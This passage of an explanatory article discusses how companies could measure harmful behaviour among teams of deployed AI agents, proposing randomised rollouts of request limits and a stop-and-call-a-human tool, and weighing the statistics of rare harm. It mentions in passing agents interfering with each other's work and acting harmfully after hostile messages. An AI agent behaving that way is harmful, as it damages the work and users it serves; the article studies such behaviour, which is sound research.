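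Published incidents can't settle such questions because they leave out the groups in which nothing went wrong. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents were working together and for how long. They would also need to know what limits the agents faced, whether they could stop, and which messages each had read before doing harm. Companies publish little of this information. Anderson notes that, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards.

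A company could learn more by using changes it has to make anyway. If it must lower the limit on requests to a shared service, it could start with a randomly chosen half of its agent teams and compare how often agents in each half interfere with each other's work. It could also start with a random half when it introduces a tool that lets agents stop and call a human. Random assignment would rule out the explanation that the busiest teams, which are also the most likely to clash, got the lowest limits.

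Hostile first messages are harder to study this way, since no company should plant insults in its customers' projects. But some teams will start with hostile messages unprompted, and researchers could check the records to see whether those teams recovered. This comparison would be weaker, because whatever provoked the first hostile message might also provoke the later ones.

Deployed systems are also the best place to study rare harm. Detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 2% to 4% takes more than two thousand simulated runs, and a large company may have that many teams of agents at work in a week. The company would still have to monitor every team equally closely, or the most closely monitored teams would appear to behave worst.
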